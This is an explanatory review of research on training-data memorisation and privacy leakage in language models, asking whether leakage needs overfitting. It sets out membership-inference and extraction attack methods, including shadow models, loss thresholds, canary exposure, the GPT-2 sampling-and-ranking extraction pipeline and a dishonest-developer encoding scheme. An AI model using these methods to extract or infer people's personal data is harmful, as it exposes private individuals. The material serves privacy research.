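# Is memorisation and privacy leakage in language models caused by overfitting, or does it persist after few epochs?

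## What do overfitting, epochs, memorisation and leakage mean?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by choosing likely continuations. Developers train it on a corpus, a large body of text mostly from the web. Such a corpus contains phone numbers and email addresses, and filters catch only some of them, as Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A trained model sometimes outputs passages of its corpus word for word, including personal details. Researchers call this leakage, a term that also covers some subtler disclosures.

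Researchers disagree about why language models memorise and leak their training data. One explanation is overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training examples than on other examples. If that is right, leakage should mostly affect small models that pass many times over little data, and a model that passes once over a vast corpus should leak almost nothing. The other explanation is that models memorise particular texts even when they do about as well, on average, on new text as on their training data. The dispute is hard to follow because "the model did not overfit" and "the model made only a few passes over its data" sound like the same claim but mean different things.

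### Loss and the generalisation gap

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. For a text of T tokens the loss is the average:

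loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower the loss. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which rises and falls with it.

*Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020) uses a nursery rhyme to show how a single document can change a model's predictions. After "Mary had a little", a model will put a high probability on "lamb". But if one training document repeats a version with "wombat" many times, the model may predict that instead. The same training steps that teach a model English also teach it the document. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would get the best possible score on the training objective by memorising which token follows every prefix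 in the corpus.

To find out whether a model has learned anything more general, developers hold back some text and compute the loss on it. This text is called the test set, or the validation set if they check the loss on it during training. The generalisation gap is the average loss on unseen text minus the average loss on training text. With a loss of 3.1 on the test set and 3.0 on the training set, the gap is 0.1. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines generalisation error in essentially the same way, but also averages over all the training sets a developer might have drawn. Developers usually train a large language model once, on one corpus, so the gap they measure applies only to that run. If the corpus contains copies of the test text, the test loss will be too low and the gap will look smaller than it is.

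The gap is the difference between two averages, so it can stay close to zero even if the model has memorised some documents. Suppose a corpus has a million documents of equal length, each with a loss of 3.0, and the model learns a hundred of them perfectly, so that their loss drops to zero. The average training loss falls by only 0.0003, which is too little to notice. Only experiments can show whether real models contain such memorised documents.

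Overfitting has two meanings. Often it means a large gap between performance on training data and on test data. The textbook page Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* describes it as fitting the training data more closely than the distribution behind them, and both Yeom and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues use the word this way. Overfitting can also mean a pattern during training, in which training loss keeps falling while test loss reaches a minimum and then rises. The online textbook ArtInt illustrates this pattern with linear regression. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, apply this second meaning to language models and say overfitting begins at the first epoch after which validation perplexity rises.

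A model can overfit by one definition but not the other. Suppose that during training the training loss falls from 3.2 to 2.5 and the test loss from 3.3 to 3.0. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.5, which many people would call overfitting. But the test loss has fallen throughout, so the model has not overfit by the second definition. The first definition also has no agreed threshold. Carlini and colleagues judged that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, did not overfit, although its training loss was roughly 10% below its test loss.

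### Epochs, duplicates and encounters

An epoch is one complete pass over the training data. Developers of large models often stop after one, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

A duplicate is another exact or near copy of a text in the data. The web contains many duplicates, such as licences, boilerplate, quotations and news stories republished on many sites. Developers try to remove them by comparing either whole documents or shorter passages. Removing only duplicate documents can leave the same paragraph in a hundred different ones. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, treat a near-duplicate of a training text as training text, on the grounds that the model has trained on the content despite small variations.

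Duplicates and additional epochs both add encounters, the total number of times a model trains on a text. This total is the number of copies in the corpus multiplied by the number of epochs. If a phone number appears 10 times in a corpus and the developer trains for 12 epochs, the model trains on it 120 times. A single epoch over a corpus with 120 copies gives the same total.

Copies should be counted here by occurrence, but some measures count documents instead. Carlini and colleagues call a string k-eidetic memorised if someone can get the model to output it and it occurs in at most k training documents. A phone number that appears 40 times on one web page and nowhere else has k = 1, the strictest grade, even though the model would be trained on it 480 times over 12 epochs.

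A second epoch doubles how often the model sees every text in the corpus, so each text keeps the same share of the training. But adding a second copy of one text doubles how often the model sees that text alone, which raises its share and lowers the share of the others.

### How leakage shows itself

A model has memorised a training text verbatim if it has encoded that text in a way that lets it reproduce the text word for word. There are other definitions. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists a counterfactual one, which measures how much the model's predictions on a text would change if the text had not been in the training data. Whatever the definition, researchers mostly have to infer memorisation from a model's outputs, and some outputs are much better evidence than others.

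The weakest evidence of memorisation is a lower loss on training text than on comparable new text. The texts must be comparable because a cliché has a low loss whether or not the model trained on that copy of it. Even a genuine difference doesn't by itself reveal anything about anyone to an outsider, but it matters for privacy because an attack can use it.

That attack is membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Yeom and colleagues set it up as a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to draw an example from the training set or from the general population, then hands it to an attacker. The attacker can query the model and must say where the example came from. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, one simple and widely used method is to compute the model's loss on the example and answer "training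 set" if it falls below a fixed threshold. Stronger attacks account for some texts being easy for any model. The attacker trains further models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

The usual score for such an attack is the AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold, and loosening the threshold produces more of both. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.0. The AUC is also the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen new one, so an attack with an AUC of 0.6 ranks six pairs in ten correctly.

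Like the gap, the AUC is an average, so an attack with a score near 0.5 may still identify a few texts with near certainty. Hayes and colleagues therefore also report the share of training texts an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few new ones. The training texts and new texts must also be comparable. If all the training texts predate a certain month and all the new ones follow it, an attacker can do well just by telling old text from recent text.

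Someone who runs a membership attack already has the text and learns only whether it was in the training data. That alone can reveal private information. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that a person's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

The strongest evidence of memorisation is extraction, which means getting a model to output memorised training text by prompting it. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if some prompt exists for which that string is the model's most likely continuation. Any string could meet this definition, since a user can ask a model to repeat it, so they use only short prompts. A common test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks how it continues. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language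 Models*, give the model 32 tokens and require it to produce the next 32 exactly. Short matches are weak evidence because a good model can guess a predictable phrase, and Cooper and colleagues ask for a comparison with text the model never trained on. A failed attempt doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised a text, because another prompt might have worked.

Extraction is the most serious of the three for privacy because it gives content to someone who did not have it. The clearest example is a secret, such as a line from a private email that the model was trained on. But much of what models reproduce was already on the public web, and the harm in repeating it is less clear.

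*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines privacy using Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a software developer might post a name, address and phone number on the code-hosting site GitHub as contact details for a project. If a chatbot gives out those details in an unrelated conversation, it shares them in a context the developer never agreed to, even though they were already public. Some public text was never legitimate, such as personal details posted to harass someone.

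Brown and colleagues also describe a woman, Alice, who texts a friend about her divorce. Deleting every message Alice wrote would still leave her news in the friend's messages. So a person has little control over how many copies of a private fact end up in a corpus, and usually can't find out the number.

### Three hypotheses

Hypothesis A is that leakage results from overfitting, meaning a large generalisation gap, and disappears when the gap closes. Carlini and colleagues described a similar view as the prevailing one at the time.

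Hypothesis B is that leakage persists even when a model's average losses on training and test text are nearly equal, because the model still memorises particular texts.

Hypothesis C is that the risk of memorisation and leakage depends on how often a model trains on a text relative to other texts, whether the repetition comes from epochs or duplicates. If so, the gap is at best a rough guide to that risk.

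A and B contradict each other, but B and C could both be true, since the texts that models memorise may simply be the ones that recur most. B and C differ over rare text. Eichin and colleagues call a memorised sequence "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurs five times or fewer. C readily explains recitation, but recollection is harder to explain this way, at least when the model has also made few passes over the data.

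The word "relative" in C needs care because more epochs over the same corpus increase the number of times the model encounters a text, but not that text's share of the training. Hayes and colleagues change both by comparing one epoch over a dataset with two epochs over half of it. The total amount of training stays the same, while each remaining text gets twice the encounters and twice the share.

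"No overfitting" and "few epochs" are separate conditions. Carlini and colleagues set out to rebut an argument that links them, which holds that large models train for a single epoch on deduplicated data, so they hardly overfit, and therefore do not leak. The step from a single epoch to little overfitting is partly right, because in one pass without duplicates every text is new when training reaches it, so the loss at that moment is in effect a test loss. But a model can also pass over a large corpus many times and keep a modest gap between training and test loss, as GPT-2 did over about 12 epochs. Even in a single epoch, a model sees a passage with 500 copies 500 times, and if the rest of the corpus is large, this barely changes the average loss.

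We therefore need runs with a small gap to distinguish A from B and C, and texts the model encountered very few times to distinguish B from C.

| Training run | If A is right | If B is right | If C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many epochs, large gap | Leakage | Leakage | Leakage, most of all for duplicated texts |
| Many epochs, small gap | No leakage | Some texts leak | Texts with many encounters leak |
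| One epoch, small gap, text with many copies | No leakage | The text may leak | The text is likely to leak |
| One epoch, small gap, text with one copy | No leakage | The text may leak | Little or no leakage |

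## Why was overfitting thought to be the cause of leakage?

Hypothesis A came from research on classifiers, models that sort records into categories. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers that predicted, for example, a shopper's buying style or a hospital patient's main procedure. These models return a probability for each category, and the attack used those probabilities for membership inference.

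### Shadow models

The attacker doesn't know which records the target model trained on, so has no examples of how it behaves on its training data. Shokri and colleagues solved this by training imitations of the target, which they called shadow models, on similar data with the same algorithm or commercial service. The attacker chooses the data for the shadow models, so knows which records each one trained on. The attacker runs those records and others it didn't train on through each shadow model, labels the resulting probabilities "in" or "out", and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. That classifier then predicts from the target model's output whether the target trained on a given record.

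Shokri and colleagues measured the attack mainly by its precision, the share of the records it identified as training records that were in the training data. They tested it on equal numbers of training and new records, so guessing gives a precision of 0.5. The table lists their results for models that Google's prediction service trained, ordered by the gap between training and test accuracy.

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack precision |
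|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |
| Shopping, 2 categories | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.056 | 0.517 |
| Shopping, 10 categories | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 |
| Hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Shopping, 20 categories | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
| Shopping, 50 categories | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 |
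| Location check-ins | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |
| Shopping, 100 categories | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |

The attack did little better than guessing when the gap was close to zero, and its precision on the shopping models rose steadily as the gap widened. In a separate test on the shopping data, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, raised test accuracy and weakened the attack, as expected if overfitting caused the leakage.

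A larger gap between training and test accuracy did not always mean more leakage. The location model had a larger gap than the 50-category shopping model but leaked much less. The shopping models also differed in their number of categories, and more categories give an attacker more probabilities to work with, so the gap may not fully explain the differences in leakage among them. On the 100-category task, two models from Amazon's service had gaps of 0.47 and 0.50, larger than the Google model's 0.34. Yet the attack's median precision was lower against the Amazon models, at 0.74 and 0.84, than against Google's, at 0.94. Shokri and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an important cause of leakage but not the only one, and that the type and structure of the model also mattered.

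### From a gap to an attack

Yeom and colleagues turned the correlation into a theorem. They scored attackers in the coin-toss game by membership advantage:

advantage = 2 × P(correct answer) − 1

An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The advantage also equals how often the attacker answers "new" for new records minus how often they do so for training records.

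Now suppose the loss on any record lies between 0 and some maximum B. The attacker computes the model's loss on the record and answers "new" with probability loss/B, and otherwise "training set". If B is 10 and the loss is 2, the attacker answers "new" one time in five. Averaged over many records, this gives:

P("new", if the record is new) = average loss on unseen records / B

P("new", if it is a training record) = average loss on training records / B

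Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage:

advantage = (average loss on unseen records − average loss on training records) / B = generalisation gap / B

If B is 10 and a language model has a training loss of 3.0 and a test loss of 3.3, the attacker answers "new" for 33% of new texts and 30% of training texts. The advantage is 0.03, so the attacker is right 51.5% of the time. A language model's loss has no natural upper limit, because the probability of a token can be arbitrarily close to zero, so B has to be chosen with some care. Setting B to 10 assumes that no text has a higher average loss per token than it would under a model that gave equal probability to about 22,000 tokens.

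The formula is simpler for a classifier. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then B is 1 and the advantage equals the gap in accuracy. The attacker answers "training set" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. Against the 100-category shopping model in the table, this crude rule would have an advantage of about 0.34.

So any gap above zero gives this attacker an advantage above zero, and in that sense overfitting is sufficient for leakage. But this result concerns membership, so it doesn't imply that anyone could extract a text, and a small gap guarantees only a small advantage. The formula also doesn't set an upper limit on leakage, since gap/B is one particular attack's advantage and a better attack may achieve more.

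In practice, simple attacks did well against overfitted models. Yeom and colleagues' attack compares the loss on a record with the model's average training loss, so it needs only one query and no shadow models. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, its precision was 0.874, compared with more than 0.99 for Shokri and colleagues' attack. On the ten-category version, the figures were 0.694 and 0.72 to 0.74. The shadow-model attack therefore probably relied heavily on the lower loss on training records.

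### Leakage without a gap

In the same paper, Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is not necessary for leakage. They imagine that whoever wrote the training software is secretly working with the attacker. For every training record, the software uses the record and a secret key to generate a random-looking input and label, and adds the pair to the training data. To test a record later, the attacker uses the same key to generate its input and label, then checks whether the model returns that label for that input. If it does, the record was very likely in the training data. Repeating the check with three keys reduces the probability of a chance match to about one in a thousand when there are ten labels.

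Yeom and colleagues tried this on image classifiers. Once the networks were large enough, the attacker's advantage was 0.9 or more on all three image collections, and the extra pairs lowered the models' accuracy by less than 0.05. The attack worked almost equally well on MNIST and CIFAR-100, even though the accuracy gap was below 0.02 for the larger MNIST models and 0.8 or more for CIFAR-100.

The scheme needs a dishonest developer, so it isn't evidence of how often ordinary training leaks data. It does show that leakage can occur without appearing in the gap. Developers measure the gap on ordinary images, but the training data leaked through the model's behaviour on inputs that only the attacker would think to try.

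### Planted secrets in small language models

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for leakage from honestly trained language models. In their opening experiment, they added one sentence containing a social security number to the Penn Treebank, a 5 MB collection of financial news. They trained a model with about 600,000 parameters to predict the text character by character, and stopped when validation loss reached its minimum. Given the sentence through the number's first three digits, the model supplied the other six.

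To measure such memorisation they planted canaries. A typical canary was "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, which allows a billion possibilities. The experimenters plant one of them, train the model, and rank all billion by the probability the model assigns to each. The exposure score is:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

If the planted canary ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30, the highest possible score. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 20, and in the middle of the list it is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list. Nothing else in the corpus helps a model predict random digits, so a canary near the top of the list is strong evidence of memorisation. In one run the canary ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability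 of the runner-up.

Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so the team often estimated exposure from a sample, and some estimates exceed the theoretical maximum. They also tested whether exposure predicted extraction in practice. With a search that follows the most probable continuations first, they could always extract a nine-digit canary if its estimated exposure was above 33, and never if it was below 31.

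The team found memorisation in quite different systems. A translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of English and Vietnamese sentences fully memorised a canary that the team had inserted four times. The team also planted a string of eight random words five times in 500 MB of Wikipedia text and trained many versions of a word-level model on it. The version with the best test performance had memorised the string well enough for it to be extracted. Models memorised real secrets too. The team trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose correspondence a US regulator had released, and extracted three of ten credit card and social security numbers in those emails.

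By contrast, Smart Compose, the model that suggests sentence endings in Gmail, was trained on billions of word sequences and showed no sign of memorising canaries that made up about one in a billion of them. Even 10,000 copies of a canary raised its exposure only to 10, far too low for extraction. Carlini and colleagues attributed the low scores to the quantity of data, since each canary appeared in training less often than it would have over many epochs.

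They also tracked exposure while training a model on only 5% of the news text, so that it would soon overfit. Test loss fell until epoch 10 and then rose. Exposure rose quickly up to epoch 10, peaked there, and was slightly lower at epoch 40, although the canary still ranked first. If overfitting caused memorisation, exposure should have climbed mainly after epoch 10. In another run, on 10% of the text, exposure reached 3 after one epoch and 8 after three.

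Standard treatments for overfitting did little to reduce memorisation. Weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, lowered the overfitting model's validation loss but had no effect on exposure. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not reduce memorisation significantly. Rounding every parameter to one of 256 values shrank the model to about a third of the size of the compressed training text, too small to store a complete copy, but the canary could still be extracted.

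The timing results show that memorisation begins before overfitting in the second sense, where test loss starts to rise, which *The Secret Sharer* calls "overtraining". This is limited evidence against hypothesis A, because that hypothesis is about the gap between training and test loss. The gap can already be large when test loss is lowest, especially after ten passes over a quarter of a megabyte of text.

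A more direct experiment, in the paper's appendix, varied the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each parameter update. Models of the same size finished with nearly identical training losses and nearly identical test losses, so the gap between the two was also nearly identical. Yet for one model size, average exposure was 9.0 with batches of 16 and 18.9 with batches of 64, a difference that the gap cannot explain.

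None of these experiments distinguishes hypothesis B from hypothesis C. Over ten epochs, the model is trained ten times on a canary that appears once in the corpus, and because the corpus is so small, the canary also makes up a fairly large share of the training data. The Smart Compose result fits hypothesis C well.

### Exposed records in models that generalise well

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, tested classifiers whose training and test accuracy differed by only about 0.01. They attacked only outliers, which are records with few close neighbours in the data. They trained reference models without these records to estimate the probability a classifier would normally give to the right category for a record it had never seen. If the target model's probability was too high to fit that pattern, they concluded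 that the record had been in its training data.

The search picked out 16 of 20,000 MNIST images. When one of these had been in the training data, the attack detected it 74% of the time, and 93% of all its detections were correct. Shadow models did no better than guessing on the same images. The attack detected the chosen census records only about 5% of the time and the chosen breast-cancer samples only about 3% of the time. The cancer result is based on eight correct detections and one false one.

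Sixteen images in 20,000 are too few to noticeably affect the generalisation gap. Long and colleagues explain the exposure by "unique influence", meaning that training on the record changes the model's outputs in a way that training on other records would not. Some of the exposed images were eights written at unusual angles. Learning them may well help a model recognise similar eights in the test set, in which case the same learning both improves generalisation and exposes the record. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor generalisation causes leakage.

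Leakage also increased with more training. After 1,000 epochs, by the paper's count, training accuracy on MNIST was 0.97 and test accuracy was 0.96. After 10,000, they were 0.99 and 0.98. The gap was 0.01 in both cases, but the attack's detection rate rose from 6% to 74%. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the outlier search selected 28 images for the shorter training and 16 for the longer. Still, a twelvefold rise with no change in the gap is hard to explain under hypothesis A.

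### From small models to large ones

By the end of 2018, there was published evidence that leakage does not require overfitting. Yet it became common to assume that large language models would leak only if they overfit. The argument was that a single epoch over deduplicated data leaves hardly any gap between training and test performance, so there should be hardly any leakage. Carlini and colleagues set out to rebut this argument in their GPT-2 study.

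They quote the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* as an example of this "prevailing wisdom". The EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, wrote it in January 2020 in reply to questions from the US Patent and Trademark Office. One question was whether existing law could deal with an AI system that produces an infringing work. The EFF answered that if a system had trained on a large number of copyrighted works, the copying from any one of them was "likely to be, at most, de minimis", a legal term for too slight to matter.

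EFF gave a different reason from the one Carlini and colleagues describe. Its comment argued that when a system takes in very many works, any single one is unlikely to have much impact on the model. With a very small training set and simplistic training, it said, a system might end up essentially reproducing one of its inputs. The comment doesn't mention overfitting, epochs or deduplication. Its example of a realistic system was a website running GPT-2, whose output it said was typically text that had never appeared before. EFF was writing about copyright and hedged its claims with "likely" and "typically", so what it said about typical output could be true even of a model that also reproduces a few people's phone numbers.

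The argument from overfitting has a logical flaw. Yeom and colleagues had proved that a generalisation gap produces leakage. Reassurance about large models would require the converse, that there is no leakage without a gap, and they had shown in the same paper that this is false. EFF's argument from numbers avoids this mistake but assumes that influence is spread more or less evenly over the training data. Long and colleagues' work on outliers had shown that it need not be, at least in classifiers.

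In 2020 it was still reasonable to think that a language model would leak little if it wasn't overfitted. Yeom and colleagues' counterexample needed a dishonest developer, and Long and colleagues had found only a handful of exposed records. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that earlier extractions from language models had involved either small models in artificial conditions, such as unusually many epochs, or attackers who already knew what kind of secret they were looking for. *The Secret Sharer* found no sign that Smart Compose, the largest system it tested, had memorised rare canaries. Nobody had yet shown that an outsider could extract training data from a large language model with a small generalisation gap and no planted secrets. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 to test whether this was possible.

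## What did the extraction study on GPT-2 show?

Carlini and colleagues released the study in December 2020 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference the following August. They attacked the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on WebText, 40 GB of text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Anyone could download the model, and its training text came from the public web, so a successful attack would not expose anything secret. But OpenAI had never released WebText, so the team had to work without access to the training data and ask OpenAI, where two of the twelve authors worked, to check their results afterwards.

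Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had already looked for memorisation in GPT-2 in the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. When they gave the model the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, it recited the rest. The speech occurs about 40 times in WebText, GPT-2's training data. But the model's output usually overlapped with WebText less than human writing did. When GPT-2 continued articles it had never seen, less than 1% of the eight-word sequences in most of its continuations also occurred in WebText, compared with a median of 2.6% for the articles' real text.

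OpenAI later told the US patent office that well-built AI systems generally do not reproduce any nontrivial part of a particular training work (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021, *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*). The extraction study tested for exceptions to this claim.

### How the attack worked

The attacker first generates a large amount of text from the model, then picks out the samples most likely to be copies of training text.

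Carlini and colleagues began with a simple version of the attack. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens, starting from an empty prompt and drawing each token from the model's 40 most likely. They then inspected the samples with the lowest perplexity. These included the whole of the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site, but nothing that was likely to be rare in the training data. The samples were also repetitive, with several hundred copies of those guidelines. Many of the top-ranked samples just repeated a single phrase, such as "I love you". They had low perplexity because such repetition is very easy to predict once it has started, not because the model had memorised them.

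To get more varied text, the team generated two more sets of 200,000 samples. For one set, they started with a high temperature, which evens out the probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often, and lowered it to normal over the first 20 tokens. The samples therefore began in unusual ways, but the model could still continue a memorised passage once it had started one. For the other set, they prompted the model with snippets of 5 to 10 tokens from web pages that they had collected by a different method from OpenAI's.

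They also needed a better way to rank the samples, since a low loss can mean that a text is either easy or memorised. A second model's loss gives an estimate of how easy the text is. For example, the largest GPT-2 might have a loss of 0.2 on both a page of "I love you" and a memorised error log. A smaller model might have a loss of 0.25 on the repeated phrase, which is easy for any model, but 2.5 on the log, which it has not memorised. The ratio of the two losses is 0.8 for the phrase and 0.08 for the log, so ranking by the ratio puts the log first. Long and colleagues had used reference models in a similar way to find exposed records in classifiers.

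A file compressor such as zlib can also serve as the second model. It shrinks repetitive text much more than random text, so the compressed size roughly measures how predictable a text is. If GPT-2 assigns high probability to a text that zlib can barely compress, GPT-2 may have memorised it.

The team used six measures in all:

- **Perplexity:** GPT-2's perplexity on the whole sample, as in the first attempt.
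- **Small:** the ratio of GPT-2's loss to that of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.
- **Medium:** the same ratio for a GPT-2 with 334 million parameters.
- **zlib:** the ratio of GPT-2's loss to the sample's compressed size.
- **Lowercase:** the ratio of GPT-2's perplexity on the sample to its perplexity on the same text without capitals. A model that has memorised a headline expects the original capitals.
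- **Window:** the lowest perplexity on any stretch of 50 tokens, which can reveal a memorised snippet inside ordinary text.

The team ranked each of three sets of samples by six measures, giving 18 rankings. From the top 1,000 samples in each ranking, they chose 100, favouring the highest ranks and skipping near-duplicates. One of four authors then searched the web for each of these 1,800 candidates and marked it as memorised if a substantial part of it matched a page exactly. OpenAI checked the candidates against WebText by looking for places where all of a text's three-token sequences occurred close together. This approximate check could wrongly confirm some texts. For the paper's exact counts of how often a text occurs, OpenAI ran a separate exact search.

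### The 604 memorised texts

The team found 604 different memorised texts among the 1,800 candidates, or about a third. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates in each ranking were memorised. Some texts appeared in several rankings, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

| Ranking measure | Web snippets | Empty prompt | Raised temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 67 | 59 | 46 |
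| Lowercase | 60 | 53 | 22 |
| Small | 58 | 41 | 42 |
| Window | 58 | 33 | 28 |
| Medium | 45 | 38 | 33 |
| Perplexity | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Different texts in total | 273 | 191 | 140 |

With an empty prompt, 9 of 100 samples selected by perplexity alone were memorised, compared with 59 of 100 selected by the zlib ratio. This ratio compares perplexity with how well the text compresses. The highest rate, 67%, came from using the zlib ratio with web snippets as prompts. These percentages describe samples near the top of a ranking, so they don't mean that two thirds of GPT-2's output is copied.

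The measures also found different kinds of text. The zlib ratio mostly found common material such as news headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string. The comparison with the Small model found 13 such strings, and the comparison with the Medium model found 10. This fits the team's reasoning that smaller models have less capacity and so should fail to memorise rare texts that the largest model has learned.

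Much of the extracted text was harmless. The largest groups were news (109 texts), software logs and error reports (79) and licences or terms of use (54). But 46 non-news texts named individuals, and 32 texts contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. In one case GPT-2 continued a short prompt with a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. Wallace and colleagues found that person's details on six web pages.

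Some outputs were harmful even though they did not copy the training data exactly. Carlini and colleagues describe a news story GPT-2 generated about a real murder, in which it named the victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer. The details came from the training data, but no training document combined them. GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from its source web pages, so deleting a page does not remove its text from a model already trained on it.

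The number 604 is a lower bound on what GPT-2 memorised. The team inspected only 1,800 of their 600,000 samples, and Carlini explains that having to check each one by hand limited the total. Their short prompts also missed a lot of memorised text. When the team always took the most likely next token, GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of pi after the prompt "3.14159" and 799 after "pi is 3.14159". The team could not reliably reproduce any of the 273 texts from the web-snippet set by reusing the original snippet, but could reproduce nearly all of them by supplying everything that came before the memorised part. Some texts were also much longer than the 256-token samples, and the team extended one into a file of 1,450 lines.

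*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) later used automated checking and found much more. It generated a billion tokens from GPT-2, about six and a half times as many as the original study, and compared them with 9 TB of web text. It found 165,628 different 50-token strings that matched exactly. This number isn't directly comparable with the original study's 604, because one long passage contains many overlapping 50-token strings. The web text was also a substitute for WebText, so a match shows that a string exists online and that GPT-2 likely, but not certainly, trained on it.

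### What "one document" means

Carlini and colleagues stress in their abstract that the attack works even on sequences that appear in just one training document. Such a sequence could still occur more than once in the training data, because k-eidetic memorisation, the study's measure of rarity, counts the documents that contain a sequence and ignores repetition within them.

GPT-2 reproduced several web links from political emails that WikiLeaks had published, and only one training document contained those links. Email programs usually copy earlier messages into each reply, so a link that someone had typed once could occur dozens of times in that document. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from WebText, but this did not remove repetition within a document.

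The personal details followed the same pattern. Carlini writes that many of the extracted samples of personal information each came from a single document, usually one that contained the information several times.

The study's clearest examples of rare text are nine random-looking strings, between 10 and 87 characters long, which, like the digits of a canary, a model could not guess. Each string occurs in only one training document, but it appears there between 10 and 311 times. The longest string appears the fewest times, 10.

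These nine strings show that memorisation at such counts is possible, but not how common it is. The team found them by searching the model's output for memorised text, so the list leaves out any strings that GPT-2 had failed to memorise. To learn how repetition affects memorisation, they needed texts with known counts, including some that the model might not reproduce.

### The Reddit links

They found suitable texts in a document on Pastebin, a site where people post plain text. The document listed Reddit users who often posted on certain topics, with links to the discussions they had commented on. Many users had commented on the same discussions, so some links occurred many times and others only a few. OpenAI confirmed that the team's counts were within 5% of the true ones.

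Each link ends in a six-character code and part of the discussion's title. The team gave three sizes of GPT-2 the text before the code and generated 10,000 continuations from each. Six lowercase letters or digits allow about two billion possible codes, so a model that had not memorised a link would have almost no chance of producing it. If a model failed, the team made the task easier by supplying the code and using beam search, which keeps track of several likely continuations at once. The table shows Carlini and colleagues' results.

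| Occurrences of the link | 1.5 billion parameters | 334 million | 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | Yes | Yes | With help |
| 113 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 76 | Yes | With help | No |
| 72 | Yes | No | No |
| 64 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 56 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 51 | Yes | With help | No |
| 51 | Yes | With help | No |
| 35 | Yes | With help | No |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 17 | No | No | No |
| 17 | No | No | No |
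| 8 | No | No | No |

Both repetition and model size affected which links the models reproduced. The largest model produced every link that occurred 33 times or more in the training data and none of the others. The smallest produced only the most frequent link, and only with help.

The exact numbers are less certain. No link occurred more than 17 but fewer than 33 times, so the largest model's threshold could be anywhere in that range. A threshold of 33 also wouldn't apply generally, since the same model had memorised a random string that occurred 10 times. The medium model produced links with 64 and 56 occurrences but missed one with 72, so something besides the count affects which links a model learns. The effect of size is also hard to express as a ratio. The paper puts the largest model's memorisation at more than 18 times the smallest's, while Carlini puts it at 10 times, and both figures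 depend on the single link that the smallest model produced with help.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the comparison of model sizes used fewer than 30 links, and they repeated it with far more text on another family of models.

### Leakage with a small gap

GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% lower than its test loss. With a gap that small, Yeom and colleagues' simple attack does barely better than chance. Yet an outsider could extract hundreds of training passages word for word. Carlini and colleagues explain that a few training texts had abnormally low losses, which don't show up in an average over the whole corpus.

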